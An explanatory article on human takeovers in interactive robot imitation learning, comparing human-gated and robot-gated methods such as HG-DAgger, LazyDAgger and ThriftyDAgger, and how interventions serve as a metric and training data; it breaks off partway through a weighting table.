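# Human interventions as a metric and a training signal in robot learning, and what they suggest for language-model agents

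## How a robot learns from a person who takes over

Interactive robot learning is a family of methods in which a person watches a robot and teaches it as it works. The robot runs a *policy*, a learned rule that maps what the robot observes to its next action. The person, or *supervisor*, can take control from the policy and give it back later. An *intervention* is one stretch of human control, from takeover to hand-back. Developers count interventions, because a robot that needs fewer of them is presumably better, and they also train the policy on them. Language-model agents (programs in which a language model carries out many-step tasks on a computer) leave a similar record whenever a user stops one midway, so the experience from robotics is relevant to them too.

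Interventions came into robot learning as a fix for a fix. The original problem was with plain copying.

### Copying demonstrations

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is *behavioural cloning*. A person steers the robot through the task repeatedly, usually by remote control, while a computer records what the robot observes and what the person does at each moment. Training is then an ordinary prediction problem, in which an optimiser adjusts the policy to match the person's action on each recorded observation as closely as possible. Nobody has to define success, and the robot does not move during training.

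The weakness is that prediction methods normally assume that test cases look like training cases, but a robot's actions change what it observes next. If a cloned driving policy steers slightly wide, the next camera image shows the road from slightly off the line, a view that the human driver, who drove well, rarely produced. The policy is a little worse on that view than on those in its training data, so it drifts further, into views where it is worse still. This is called *compounding error*.

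*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a cloned policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. Here $T$ is the number of steps in the task, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ is the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert, measured in the states that *the expert* visits. The bound is quadratic roughly because the policy has $T$ chances to make a mistake, each with probability about $\epsilon$, and after a mistake it may be lost for all the remaining steps, of which there are up to $T$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound is equivalent to 10 steps at maximum cost in a 100-step task and 40 in a 200-step task. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

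That is a worst case, and a task in which small drifts correct themselves will go much better. But some problems do reach the bound, and more demonstrations do not necessarily help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a video game by cloning a human player. The track floats in space, so a badly steered kart can fall off. Additional laps of demonstration did not improve the controller. The laps were all much alike, and none showed a kart about to go over the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed how to get out after walking up against one, and the cloned Mario would get stuck there.

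### Labelling the states that the robot reaches

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), is to get the expert's answers in the places where the learner actually ends up:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the developers train a first policy on the demonstrations.
2. That policy runs, mistakes and all.
3. For every state in the run, the expert supplies the action that he or she would have taken there.
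4. The developers add these labels to the data, retrain on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds they keep whichever policy did best in validation. (An optional setting hands some randomly chosen steps of each run to the expert, so that a hopeless early policy does not fill the data set with irrelevant states.)

With DAgger the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15.

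DAgger's guarantee is that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, the total cost of at least one of the policies exceeds the expert's by at most about $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy in hindsight, measured over all the states that the successive learners visited, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. The bound grows linearly in $T$ as long as an expert could recover from the robot's mistakes within a few steps, which keeps $u$ small. Where a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping a glass, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows quadratically in $T$. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, an assumption that deep neural networks break, so for most current robot policies the guarantee gives a reason to expect DAgger to work but doesn't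 prove that it will.

A policy can also have a small $\epsilon_N$ and still perform badly. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a race with a fork, where one road is paved and the other is a muddy track. A policy that takes the muddy track and then drives it as the expert would disagrees with the expert exactly once, so its measured error is tiny, but it loses the race. The paper also constructs a small artificial problem in which plain demonstrations lead to the best policy in the limit, while DAgger has some chance of settling on a worse one forever.

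DAgger's advantage over cloning depends on the learner. Laskey and colleagues compared the two on 100 random grid worlds with a simulated supervisor. DAgger did clearly better when the learner was a linear model too simple to represent the supervisor's behaviour. When the learner was a deep decision tree, both methods reached the supervisor's level at the same speed, even when they randomly scrambled some of the labels. This makes sense, because a model flexible enough to drive $\epsilon$ close to zero leaves little error to compound.

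The advantage has also held in tasks harder than a 15-by-15 grid. In a test on retrieving objects from dense clutter, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports that cloning from 26,373 labels succeeded 66.7% of the time. With the same number of labels, DAgger, which draws on states the learner has visited, succeeded 87.8% of the time. With 111,555 labels, cloning reached 78.8% and DAgger 90.7%. This is strong evidence that where the labels come from matters, as well as how many there are.

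### Labels from a person who is not in control

All of this assumes an expert who can give the right answer in any state, on request, tens of thousands of times. A planning program can do that, but a person mostly can't, because in step 3 the person has to say what he or she *would* have done while the robot does something else.

Laskey and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster, using ten Berkeley students as teachers. In one condition a student gave 60 demonstrations with a game controller. In the other the student gave 20 demonstrations and then labelled 40 runs of the robot's own policy, watching each run at half speed and indicating with a mouse where the arm should have gone. Policies from the first condition succeeded about 60% of the time, and those from the second about 40%. The study was small, and the result mixes two causes.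 The students may have labelled poorly, but the robot's bad runs also led into awkward positions that call for complicated manoeuvres and are harder to learn from. To check the labels, the experimenters asked five of the students to drive the arm and then label their own driving through the mouse interface. The correlation between their driving and their labels, which would be 1 for perfect labellers, was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation. This suggests that poor labels were at least a good part of the explanation.

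An earlier team had trained a small quadrotor to avoid collisions in the same way, with a person labelling each flight afterwards from slowed-down video. *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2020) notes that such labels can blur the difference between a minor course correction and a sharp turn. A person who never holds the controls also cannot stop the aircraft from hitting something.

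Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people are bad at labelling actions for a robot because they normally steer by acting, seeing the effect and adjusting. A labeller sees no effect, since the robot never carries out the labelled action. Carrying out the expert's action on some randomly chosen steps hardly helps, because the controls then respond only some of the time, which feels like lag. Pilots tend to overcorrect when an aircraft seems to respond only partly to their controls. In Kelly and colleagues' simulated driving task, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the human's share of control shrank. They suspect that lag spoiled the labels, though they did not test this directly.

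A person can also control the robot instead of annotating its states. *Fighting Failures with FIRE* (2020) notes that people find this a much easier way to produce labels, since their actions are recorded automatically. If the policy drives until something goes wrong, and the person then has uninterrupted control until it is fixed, the data still come from problems the policy caused, and the person can act normally. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger, a later method, has the robot ask for help.

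### One intervention, start to end

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, worked with a car one-tenth the size of a real one, which had to get round a rectangular course without touching the walls. At each step the policy picks one of 64 short pre-planned manoeuvres. The supervisor watches, with instructions to step in when the car is about to hit something or drives jerkily. Suppose that one run at a right-hand corner goes like this (the step numbers are invented, the labelling scheme is theirs):

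| Steps | In control | What happens | How the steps enter training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | policy | drives down the corridor | good enough |
| 26–40 | policy | turns too late and heads for the wall | bad |
| 41–52 | supervisor | steers clear, straightens the car, hands back | actions to imitate |
| 53–70 | policy | drives on | good enough |

This record holds three pieces of information. The first is that a person intervened once in this run. Adding up the interventions over many runs gives an *intervention count*, a metric a developer can chart.

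Second, the supervisor took over at step 41, which suggests that the driving just before was bad. The supervisor was also free to step in at earlier steps, such as step 10, and didn't, so they were, in effect, content with those steps. The *intervention signal* is the fact that the supervisor stepped in at a given moment, apart from anything they did next. Using it takes some guesswork, since nobody marked the step where things went wrong. Spencer and colleagues blamed the last 15 steps before the takeover, which here would start at step 26, because their controller plans 15 steps ahead. A slower supervisor or a different robot would call for a different number.

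Third, the twelve steps of human driving are the *correction*. They are state-and-action pairs like those in behavioural cloning, except that they start beside a wall.

When a person takes over from a robot, they both evaluate and correct it. *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, distinguishes *evaluation*, where a person rates what the robot did, from *correction*, where a person indicates what it should have done. An evaluation is easy to give but offers little guidance, while a correction is specific but requires the person to identify the error accurately. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) reports that, in tasks where a robot handles objects, people tend to step in as the robot struggles to enter a narrow, difficult part of the task and hand back control once it is through. The robot can therefore learn where the hard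 part is from the timing of the takeover, and how to get past it from the correction.

A robot can also learn different lessons from the timing of a takeover and from the correction itself. If the supervisor rescues the robot by slamming on the brakes, a policy that copies the correction learns to slam on the brakes, when the useful lesson was to avoid getting into that position. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use this example to motivate *RLIF*, a method that trains on the timing and does not need the correction to be any good. But a robot that learns only from the timing has to find out for itself what it should have done at step 26. Both approaches are in current use, and *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) cites methods of each kind.

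The count looks like the simplest of the three, but it can be reported in several ways. The run above has one intervention per episode. The supervisor was in control for 12 of 70 steps, or 17%. At the car's pace, about 3 metres in 15 steps, it is also one intervention per 14 metres. Kelly and colleagues report collisions and road departures per metre, while Spencer and colleagues report how many steps of expert control the car needed before it stopped hitting things. Interventions per hour is a common unit for robots, but converting it into the others requires knowing how fast the robot moves and how long each rescue lasts.

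A single takeover therefore adds to the intervention count and supplies two kinds of training data. Simulations by Spencer and colleagues give one reason to doubt that the same record can serve both purposes. The researchers could set how badly the car had to drive before a simulated supervisor stepped in. At the most lenient setting, the supervisor almost never intervened, so the car failed to learn for lack of criticism and examples, even though its intervention count would have looked excellent.

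## Choosing who starts an intervention

The *gate* is the rule or person that decides, at each moment, whether the human or the policy is in control. In *human-gated* learning, the supervisor decides when to take over and when to hand back control. In *robot-gated* learning, the system decides when to call the supervisor, who can do other things until then. The choice affects how safe training is, what data it produces, and how much of the supervisor's time it takes. It also changes what an intervention count measures. A human-gated count depends on how strict the supervisor is, as Spencer and colleagues showed with a lenient simulated supervisor, while a robot-gated count depends largely on a threshold that a developer picked.

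### Human gating: HG-DAgger

HG-DAgger, the method of Kelly and colleagues, keeps DAgger's loop of running the policy, adding labels and retraining. What changes is who drives. Suppose there is a set $\mathcal{P}$ of situations in which the supervisor is content to let the policy carry on (the *permitted set*). The gate $g$ is then 1 when the current state $x_t$ lies outside $\mathcal{P}$ and 0 when it lies inside, and the car's action at step $t$ in training round $i$ is

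$$\pi_i(x_t) = \begin{cases} \pi_H(x_t) & \text{if } g(x_t) = 1,\\ \pi_{N_i}(o_t) & \text{if } g(x_t) = 0. \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the human's choice of action and $\pi_{N_i}$ is the current policy's (N for "novice"). Since $g$ is either 0 or 1, either the human or the policy always has complete control. DAgger uses a weighted coin toss at every step instead of $g$. In the formula, the human sees the whole situation $x_t$, but the policy gets only its sensor readings $o_t$. $\mathcal{P}$ exists only in the supervisor's judgement, and the only evidence of its boundary is the moments when the supervisor takes over.

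In each round, the policy drives until the supervisor sees that it has got into an unsafe situation. The supervisor then steers the car back to somewhere safe and stable and returns control to the policy. The computer records training labels only during these recoveries.

The policy therefore learns ordinary driving from the demonstrations it started with, and learns from the interventions how to get back to ordinary driving. (A policy that needs fewer rescues also produces fewer labels, which becomes a problem later.)

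HG-DAgger also produces a measure of where the finished policy is likely to fail. The policy is an *ensemble*, meaning several neural networks that have learned the same task. On familiar observations the networks propose similar actions, and on unfamiliar ones they tend to disagree. Kelly and colleagues measure this disagreement and call it *doubt*:

$$d_N(o_t) = \lVert \mathrm{diag}(C_t) \rVert_2,$$

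where $C_t$ is the covariance matrix of the networks' proposals. Its diagonal holds one variance for steering and one for speed, and the formula combines them into a single number.

Whenever the supervisor takes over, the computer logs the policy's doubt at that moment. The threshold $\tau$ is the average of the last 25% of these entries. Kelly and colleagues drop the early entries because they come from poor policies that differ greatly from the final one, but they keep a quarter of the log so that the average does not depend on only a few takeovers. The estimated safe set consists of the states where doubt is at most $\tau$.

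Kelly and colleagues used this threshold to judge the finished policy, and it had no influence on who drove during training. An existing method, EnsembleDAgger, used doubt as an automatic gate but included no way to choose the threshold. Kelly and colleagues showed how to derive one from a person's behaviour.

The HG-DAgger experiments used a two-lane, one-way road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres, in one lane or the other. The policy had to weave between the cars using seven input numbers, such as its own car's speed and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. Cloning on 10,000 labels from a human driver produced a starting policy. DAgger, HG-DAgger and further cloning each refined that policy over five rounds, with 2,000 new labels per round. In simulation, HG-DAgger's rate of collisions and road departures per metre fell faster than the other two methods' and did not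 rise again in late rounds as DAgger's did.

The HG-DAgger paper tests its safe set by starting the finished policy from states inside and outside the set. Both groups came from the same limited range of positions, headings and speeds, so that the outside group would not consist of hopeless cases. The policy had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre when started inside the set, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 when started outside it, where departures also lasted more than twice as long. So doubt, calibrated on when a person had taken over, predicted fairly well where the policy would fail without anyone to intervene.

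It is unclear how well this would carry over to a policy that works from camera images, and the results are sensitive to the threshold. When the researchers used doubt to map which parts of the road were dangerous, the learned $\tau$ was close to the best possible value across 40 random layouts, but a threshold higher by a fairly small factor marked dangerous areas as safe.

The last test used a real car with simulated obstacles. A safety driver sat in the car throughout, and the supervisor took over by turning a second steering wheel and handed back control by pressing a button. Over about a kilometre of test driving each, the cloned policy had one collision and six road departures, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the HG-DAgger policy had none. The HG-DAgger policy's steering was also about 21% closer to the human driver's than the DAgger policy's was, on a statistical measure of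 distance. Kelly and colleagues warn that there is too little data for statistical significance, and say that the result should mainly be read as a hint that the method deserves more real-world testing. That seems right, because the difference between one collision and none in a kilometre is almost no evidence, though the cloned policy's six departures are harder to attribute to chance.

They attach one more condition in a footnote: HG-DAgger is unsuitable wherever the human expert can't quickly spot and react to danger.

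### Robot gating: SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger

Human gating also requires someone to watch the whole time, even when nothing goes wrong, and the intervention count leaves out that effort.

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, which trains a second network, the *safety policy*, alongside the driving policy. Without consulting the expert, the safety policy predicts whether the driving policy's steering would differ from the expert's by more than a fixed amount. If it predicts a small difference, the driving policy controls the car. Otherwise the expert drives, and only these steps go into the training data. Zhang and Cho set the cut-off so that about a fifth of the initial training examples counted as unsafe. The frames that the safety policy flagged seemed mostly to show other cars nearby or a sharp bend ahead.

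The experiments took place in a racing simulator, and the expert was a rule-based program that could read the other cars' positions directly. The cloned policy drove poorly by itself, but with the safety policy switching the expert in, it completed three unfamiliar tracks perfectly. The expert drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly alone. It got there much faster than with plain DAgger, even though both methods trained on the same number of new labels. SafeDAgger took its labels from the steps flagged as unsafe, while DAgger took them from a random sample.

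But no person took part, and a program can take over instantly without having to look up and work out what is going on. Zhang and Cho tried one run in which the safety policy predicted trouble a second ahead, with similar results. A second's warning, or 22 metres at 50 miles per hour, would help a human driver a little.

SafeDAgger's frequent switching would also have been hard on a human expert. It uses the same prediction to call the expert and to send the expert away, and that prediction can change after a step or two, before the robot is really out of trouble. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of the time this can take. If each switch between human and robot control takes $L$ units of time and each action takes one, a supervisor who takes over ten times for two actions each spends $20L + 20$ units. One who takes over twice for ten actions each performs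 the same number of actions but spends $4L + 20$. With $L = 5$, that is 120 units against 40.

LazyDAgger uses SafeDAgger's rule for calling the supervisor but a different rule for handing control back. While the supervisor is in control, the system can compare the supervisor's actions directly with those the policy would have taken, instead of predicting the difference. It returns control to the policy only when this difference falls below a second, stricter threshold. The gap between the two thresholds keeps control from switching back and forth rapidly. LazyDAgger also adds a little random noise to the supervisor's actions so that the data cover more of the states near where the policy had trouble.

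In three simulated walking and running tasks, again with a program as supervisor, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger, and its policies were as good or better. It took less of the supervisor's time in the first task however fast the switch, but in the other two only if the switch time $L$ was longer than 4.3 and 7.6 actions, respectively. When switching takes almost no time, SafeDAgger's many short interventions may be the better choice.

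A physical experiment did involve a human. A robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up with the camera and fold it into a triangle. The researchers cloned a policy from 20 demonstrations, froze it, and varied only the gate, with ten trials each:

- With no help available, the policy never completed the task.
- With SafeDAgger's gate it succeeded twice, with 53 switches and 34 human actions in total.
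- With LazyDAgger's gate it succeeded eight times, with 21 switches and 43 human actions.

So a small amount of extra human work, in longer stretches, accounted for most of the difference. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot needed help but did not request it, which also happened three times with SafeDAgger's gate. LazyDAgger improves how interventions end, so it does not prevent these missed requests.

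### ThriftyDAgger and the intervention budget

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) changed the rule for when a robot asks a human for help. They argue that the difference between the robot's action and the human's is a poor guide to danger, because it ignores how much precision the moment requires. A gripper moving through empty air can take a very different path from the human's and do no harm, but the same difference as it closes on an object will lose the grasp. Unfamiliarity alone is also a poor guide, because the robot may have attempted the same precise step many times and still be bad at it.

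ThriftyDAgger therefore has the robot ask for help when a state is either novel or risky. It measures novelty much as HG-DAgger measures doubt. It trains five networks on the task, each on its own random resample of the human's data, and defines novelty as the variance of their proposed actions, averaged over the components of the action.

*Risk* is new. A further network estimates the robot's chances of finishing the task from here:

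$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, \mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{G}}(s_{t'})\right], \qquad \text{Risk}(s_t,a_t) = 1 - Q(s_t,a_t).$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of states in which the task is complete, and $\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{G}}$ is 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere. An episode ends at the first success, so $Q$ is the probability that the current policy will succeed, slightly discounted for later success ($\gamma$ was 0.9999). The network is trained toward a target of 1 for a step that reaches the goal, and $\gamma$ times its own estimate for the next step otherwise. A rough estimate is enough because it is used only to distinguish risky states from the rest, not to choose actions.

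The switching rules are:

- **Asking.** The robot asks for help if novelty is above a threshold $\delta_h$ or risk is above a threshold $\beta_h$.
- **Handing back.** The supervisor keeps control until the squared difference between the human's action and the policy's is below $\delta_r$ *and* risk is below $\beta_r$. As in LazyDAgger, $\beta_r$ is lower than $\beta_h$, which makes interventions longer.

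These four thresholds would be a lot to tune by hand, so ThriftyDAgger has the user choose only the *intervention budget* $\alpha_h$, the proportion of steps at which the robot should ask for help. The system sets $\beta_h$ and $\delta_h$ at the $(1-\alpha_h)$ quantiles of risk and novelty over all the states the policy has visited. With $\alpha_h = 0.01$, the value in the experiments, the robot asks for help when a state is riskier or more novel than 99% of past states. For handing control back, $\beta_r$ is the median risk and $\delta_r$ is the average difference between the human's actions and the policy's. The system updates the thresholds during training.

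The budget allows about 2% in total, because novelty and risk each have their own 1%. In the main experiment, novelty triggered requests at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%. More importantly, the budget limits how often interventions start but not how long they last.

### What the robot's requests were worth

The main experiment was a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and places it over a cylinder ("peg insertion"). Each method started from the same 30 human demonstrations, except for plain cloning, which got 45 to make up for its lack of interventions. A person then supervised 10,000 steps of training from a keyboard. The per-episode figures below come from the paper and cover only training episodes that ended in success. The *human share of steps* is calculated from the paper's totals for all episodes. *Autonomous success rate* is the share of tasks the finished policy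 completed when nobody could intervene.

| Method | Interventions per successful episode | Human actions per successful episode | Human share of steps in training | Autonomous success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | none | none | none | 24/100 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 15% | 24/100 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 10% | 48/100 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 17% | 57/100 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 42% | 73/100 |

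ThriftyDAgger had the fewest interventions per episode and the best policy. Hoque and colleagues conclude from the comparison with HG-DAgger that the robot's requests were as informative as the interventions a knowledgeable human chose to make.

In other words, the robot requested help at the right times. But with a budget of 1%, the human controlled the robot for 42% of the steps. The average intervention lasted about 49 steps under ThriftyDAgger and 14 under HG-DAgger, so ThriftyDAgger's policy learned from 4,153 new human actions and HG-DAgger's from 1,705. Some of the gap between 73 and 57 may come from the extra data, and the experiment can't separate that effect from better timing.

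A second simulated task, stacking one block on another, gives some reason to suspect that the amount of data affected the comparison. ThriftyDAgger again had many more new human actions than HG-DAgger (4,196 against 2,858), but this time it did slightly worse, succeeding 52 times out of 100 against 56. The amount of data isn't the only factor, though, since in peg insertion LazyDAgger's policy trained on fewer human actions in total than the cloned one and succeeded twice as often.

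Both of ThriftyDAgger's tests for when to ask for human help, novelty and risk, seem to be necessary. Removing either test lowered its success rate in peg insertion from 73% to 49%. In block stacking, the rate fell from 52% to 8% without the novelty test and to 31% without the risk test.

The researchers also trained a physical surgical robot to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, working from small camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 supervised steps, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, HG-DAgger's in 10 and the cloned policy in none. ThriftyDAgger had 27 interventions in training and HG-DAgger had 31. These differences are too small to rank the two gates, but either one is obviously much better than cloning here. (Hoque and colleagues also ran the finished policies with a supervisor on call, which matters for how to report a count.)

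### One person, three robots

In all of these comparisons one person supervised one robot, and none counted the time HG-DAgger's supervisor spent watching. ThriftyDAgger's user study measured the burden of watching. Ten people aged 18 to 37, some of whom knew nothing about robotics, each supervised three simulated robots, all doing the peg task.

For the three robot-gated methods, the participants played a memory card game until a chime told them that a robot needed help. They then steered that robot until it no longer needed them, dealt with any others in the queue, and went back to their cards. With HG-DAgger there was no card game. The participants watched all three robots on a screen and stepped in when they thought it best. Everyone tried all four methods, in random order, for 350 steps each. The averages were:

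| Method | Tasks completed by the three robots | Interventions | Human actions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | not played |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 |

Surprisingly, people who gave the robots their full attention under HG-DAgger got no more work out of them than people who played cards under LazyDAgger, and much less than people who played cards under ThriftyDAgger. Participants said that keeping track of three robots at once was cumbersome, and they rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and more frustrating than the other two methods. They complained that SafeDAgger kept interrupting them, often in situations very similar to the last one.

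The participants spent 533 seconds on average actually steering robots under HG-DAgger and 365 under ThriftyDAgger. But under HG-DAgger they also had to pay attention for the rest of the session, which was 793 seconds in all. (Some of that is an artefact, since drawing three views at once slowed down the simulation.)

The study is small, and the people who designed ThriftyDAgger ran it on a task they had already used to test the method. SafeDAgger may have been at a disadvantage because its threshold came from its original driving experiments. Still, the gap between 9.2 and 5.1 completed tasks is large compared with the variation among participants, about 2 tasks either way.

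### Which gate fits

The choice depends mostly on the number of robots. If someone has to be next to the robot anyway, like a safety driver in a test car, watching takes little extra effort, and letting that person decide when to intervene gives better protection. With three robots, watching was already a bad use of people's time, and it presumably gets worse with thirty.

The human gate does best at preventing failures during training. In the peg experiment, all 83 HG-DAgger training episodes succeeded with the supervisor's help. Under ThriftyDAgger 76 of 86 succeeded, under SafeDAgger 48 of 73, and under LazyDAgger 37 of 67, even though help was available on request in all of them. In block stacking, 1 of 125 episodes failed under HG-DAgger and 9 of 120 under ThriftyDAgger. These failures were only simulator timeouts, but a robot gate that misses one case in ten isn't good enough if a failure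 means a broken robot or an injured person.

A person can gate well only if trouble is visible early enough to act on, which is the reason for Kelly and colleagues' footnote. Robot gating usually also requires that the robot can stop and wait. LazyDAgger explicitly assumes that the task can pause during a handover. That works for folding cloth but not for a car in traffic, where an alert to a distracted person would come much too late. Some tasks are too fast for either gate and need an automatic fallback, such as the more conservative controller that Kelly and colleagues suggest switching back to when doubt is high.

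Handing control back is also harder for people than it looks. Hoque and colleagues point out in *LazyDAgger* that a supervisor who returns control has to guess how the robot will behave next. A robot-gated system can compare the policy's actions with the human's to check whether they now match.

The two kinds of gate can also be combined. An older method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, let the expert step in at any time and let the robot ask for help when its confidence was low. Kelly and colleagues objected that the robot's requests bring back the frequent switching that makes people control badly, although LazyDAgger's longer interventions partly address this objection. Hoque and colleagues suggest in *ThriftyDAgger* that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators are around, and higher in training than in deployment.

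### Robot gates since 2025

SafeDAgger's threshold and ThriftyDAgger's budget are both fixed in advance, but the policy keeps changing. Under a fixed budget, the robot asks for help at about the same rate whether its policy is very poor or nearly perfect, so it gets too little help when the policy is poor and wastes the supervisor's time when the policy is good.

*ASkDAgger* has the user specify a result in place of a rate. Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues (2025), in *ASKDAGGER*, offer a choice of three targets. *Sensitivity* is the share of the robot's bad plans about which it asks. *Specificity* is the share of its good plans that it carries out without asking. The third target is a minimum success rate for the robot and teacher together. The system then moves the threshold to hit the target:

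1. When the robot asks, it shows the teacher what it plans to do, and the teacher says whether the plan is any good. Each answer pairs a level of uncertainty with a success or a failure.
2. From recent answers the system fits a curve for the probability of failure at each level of uncertainty. It first shifts the older uncertainty values to allow for what the policy has learned since.
3. When the robot acted without asking, nobody judged the plan, so the system draws a made-up verdict from the curve. It then looks for the threshold that meets the target, repeats this with fresh draws, and takes the median.
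4. The robot also asks at random, with a fixed probability (20% in the robot experiments), however confident it is.

The random requests in step 4 address the failures seen in LazyDAgger, in which the robot needed help but never requested it. If the teacher sees only uncertain plans, the system gets no data about confident mistakes. Random requests supply that data and also catch some of the mistakes. If $\sigma_\gamma$ is the sensitivity of the threshold alone and $p$ is the probability of a random request, the overall sensitivity is $\sigma_\gamma + p(1-\sigma_\gamma)$. With $p = 0.2$, the threshold needs a sensitivity of only 87.5% to reach 90% overall.

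The teacher's answer is also useful as training data. The teacher can approve a plan with one click, and the plan becomes a demonstration. If the plan is wrong, the teacher supplies the right action and may also relabel the mistake. For example, if a robot should fetch the yellow bolt but plans to fetch the red one, the teacher can relabel its plan as a good demonstration of fetching the red one.

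On simulated pick-and-place tasks with spoken-style commands such as "put the [object] in the [colour] bowl", Luijkx and colleagues report that their policies matched or outperformed those trained with SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, with far fewer teacher demonstrations. The advantage was clearest for objects never mentioned in the training commands, because relabelled mistakes had sometimes included them. Sensitivity stayed near the 90% target both in simulation and when a physical arm learned to put bolts into a model engine. Later in the physical run, most of the new data came from approvals.

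The method has a narrower scope than the others in this section. It suits robots that choose among ready-made skills, such as "pick at this point", and the teacher normally has to be able to judge the plan before the robot carries it out. A teacher can't approve each action of a policy that steers thirty times a second. Luijkx and colleagues didn't run a study with participants, so nobody knows whether approving many actions is less tiring than taking over a few times.

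Another approach is to learn the gate itself from people. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) finds that, in a driving simulator, uncertainty estimates don't match well with when a human supervisor chooses to intervene. It instead trains a gate that imitates the human's decisions about when to step in and adjusts as the policy improves. This extends HG-DAgger's idea of learning a threshold from takeovers. The gate presumably also copies the supervisor's faults, such as being too lenient.

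Other recent work reduces the effort a request takes or changes when it is made. The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) can ask a clarifying question first, and it requests a takeover only if none of the actions the policy can generate would do the task. It had a lower human intervention rate than HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger. That result depends on counting a question as one step of intervention, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering. This is fair if the person is already there. If the person has to leave other work to read the question, switching takes as much effort as it does for a takeover, and one step is too low.

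*Assistron* (2026) does not estimate whether the robot is about to fail. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements, does the reaching. When the system predicts that the robot is about to grasp or release something, it hands control to the user and takes it back afterward. The user can also step in at other times. This is more a way of sharing the work than of training the robot, but it gives the human control where people tend to step in anyway, at the narrow and difficult part of the task. A count of interventions under this rule would mostly reflect how many things the robot has to pick up and put down.

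Finally, a robot can be in trouble that a human can't help with. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a robot navigating an environment chooses at each step whether to continue or ask, and it learns from its own state and the outcomes of earlier requests whether asking is likely to help. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate measures only how likely the robot is to fail alone, so a robot using it will call the supervisor as readily when the situation is hopeless as when a person could fix it in seconds.

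## Training on what the person did

An intervention leaves a correction in the log regardless of which gate started it. Developers can train the policy to copy the correction exactly, or they can treat it as ordinary experience that may or may not have gone well. The choice depends on how good they think the person's actions are.

### Adding corrections to the demonstrations

HG-DAgger gives every correction the same weight as a demonstration and does not use the robot's own steps. This assumes that everything the person does is worth copying and that there are enough corrections to make a difference. The second assumption becomes less likely to hold as the policy improves and the person makes fewer corrections.

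Training a policy more heavily on its corrections can make it worse. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, tried this as a baseline on three two-armed tasks with soft objects, such as putting a marker into a pencil pouch and zipping it up. They fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on a mixture of half demonstrations and half corrections. On two of the three tasks, the result was worse than the model they had started from, which had seen no corrections. They attribute this to the mixture skewing the training towards situations in which people intervene, which apparently can make a robot worse at ordinary work because it sees too little of it.

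### Sirius: weighting each sample by its source

The robot's own steps could supply training examples of ordinary work, since most were fine, but some were the mistakes that made the person step in.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, built a system called Sirius to separate the two. A robot arm does its job while a person watches and takes over with a desktop controller when necessary. The developers retrain the policy in rounds on everything collected so far. Every sample belongs to one of four classes $c$: demonstrations, corrections, the robot's last 15 steps before a takeover, and all its other steps. Training is behavioural cloning in which a sample of class $c$ has the weight

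$$w(c) = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)},$$

where $P(c)$ is the class's actual share of the data and $P^*(c)$ is the share that the developers want it to have. Liu and colleagues set $P^*$ to one half for corrections and to zero for the steps just before a takeover. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and the robot's other steps get whatever is left. With some invented proportions, the weights come out like this:

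| Source | Actual share | Wanted share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Last 15 robot steps before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
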